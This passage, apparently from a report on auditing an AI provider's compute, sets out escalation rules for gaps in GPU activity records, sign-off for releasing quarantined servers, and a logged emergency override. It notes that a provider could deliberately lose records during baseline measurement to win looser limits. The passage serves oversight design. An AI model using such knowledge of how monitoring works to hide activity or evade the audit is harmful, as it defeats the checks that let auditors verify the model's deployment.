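| More than 25 gaps in a day | Investigate all of them, and mark the day undecidable if the claim's tolerance is exceeded | None |
| GPU silent for an hour, or an investigation finds unexplained activity | Inspect the server | The provider disconnects that server |
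| Many servers silent, and the claim concerns serious harm | Withhold the verdict and inspect the site | High-risk uses stop or return to the last approved model |

The numbers are only starting points. Accidental failures come in clusters, because a server crash interrupts records from eight GPUs at once and the server may take ten minutes to restart. The auditor should measure the fleet's normal losses for several weeks before fixing the limits, preferably with its own staff watching some of the repairs. Without that oversight, the provider could deliberately lose records during those weeks to obtain a generous limit.

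Pathak and Jain's system quarantines an agent immediately after a burst of violations, and only a human operator can release it. In a provider audit, the operator works for the audited party, so releasing a disconnected server should also require the auditor's signature.

The provider still needs a way to keep an essential service running when the rule requires it to stop, particularly if an attacker is blocking the evidence. A named manager should be able to override the stop for a fixed time, such as 24 hours, by signing a statement of the reason and sending it to the auditor and an outside log. The override keeps customers connected but does not change the verdict, which remains undecidable until the evidence arrives. The auditor should report the number of overrides along with the verdict, because a service that needs one every week in practice fails open.
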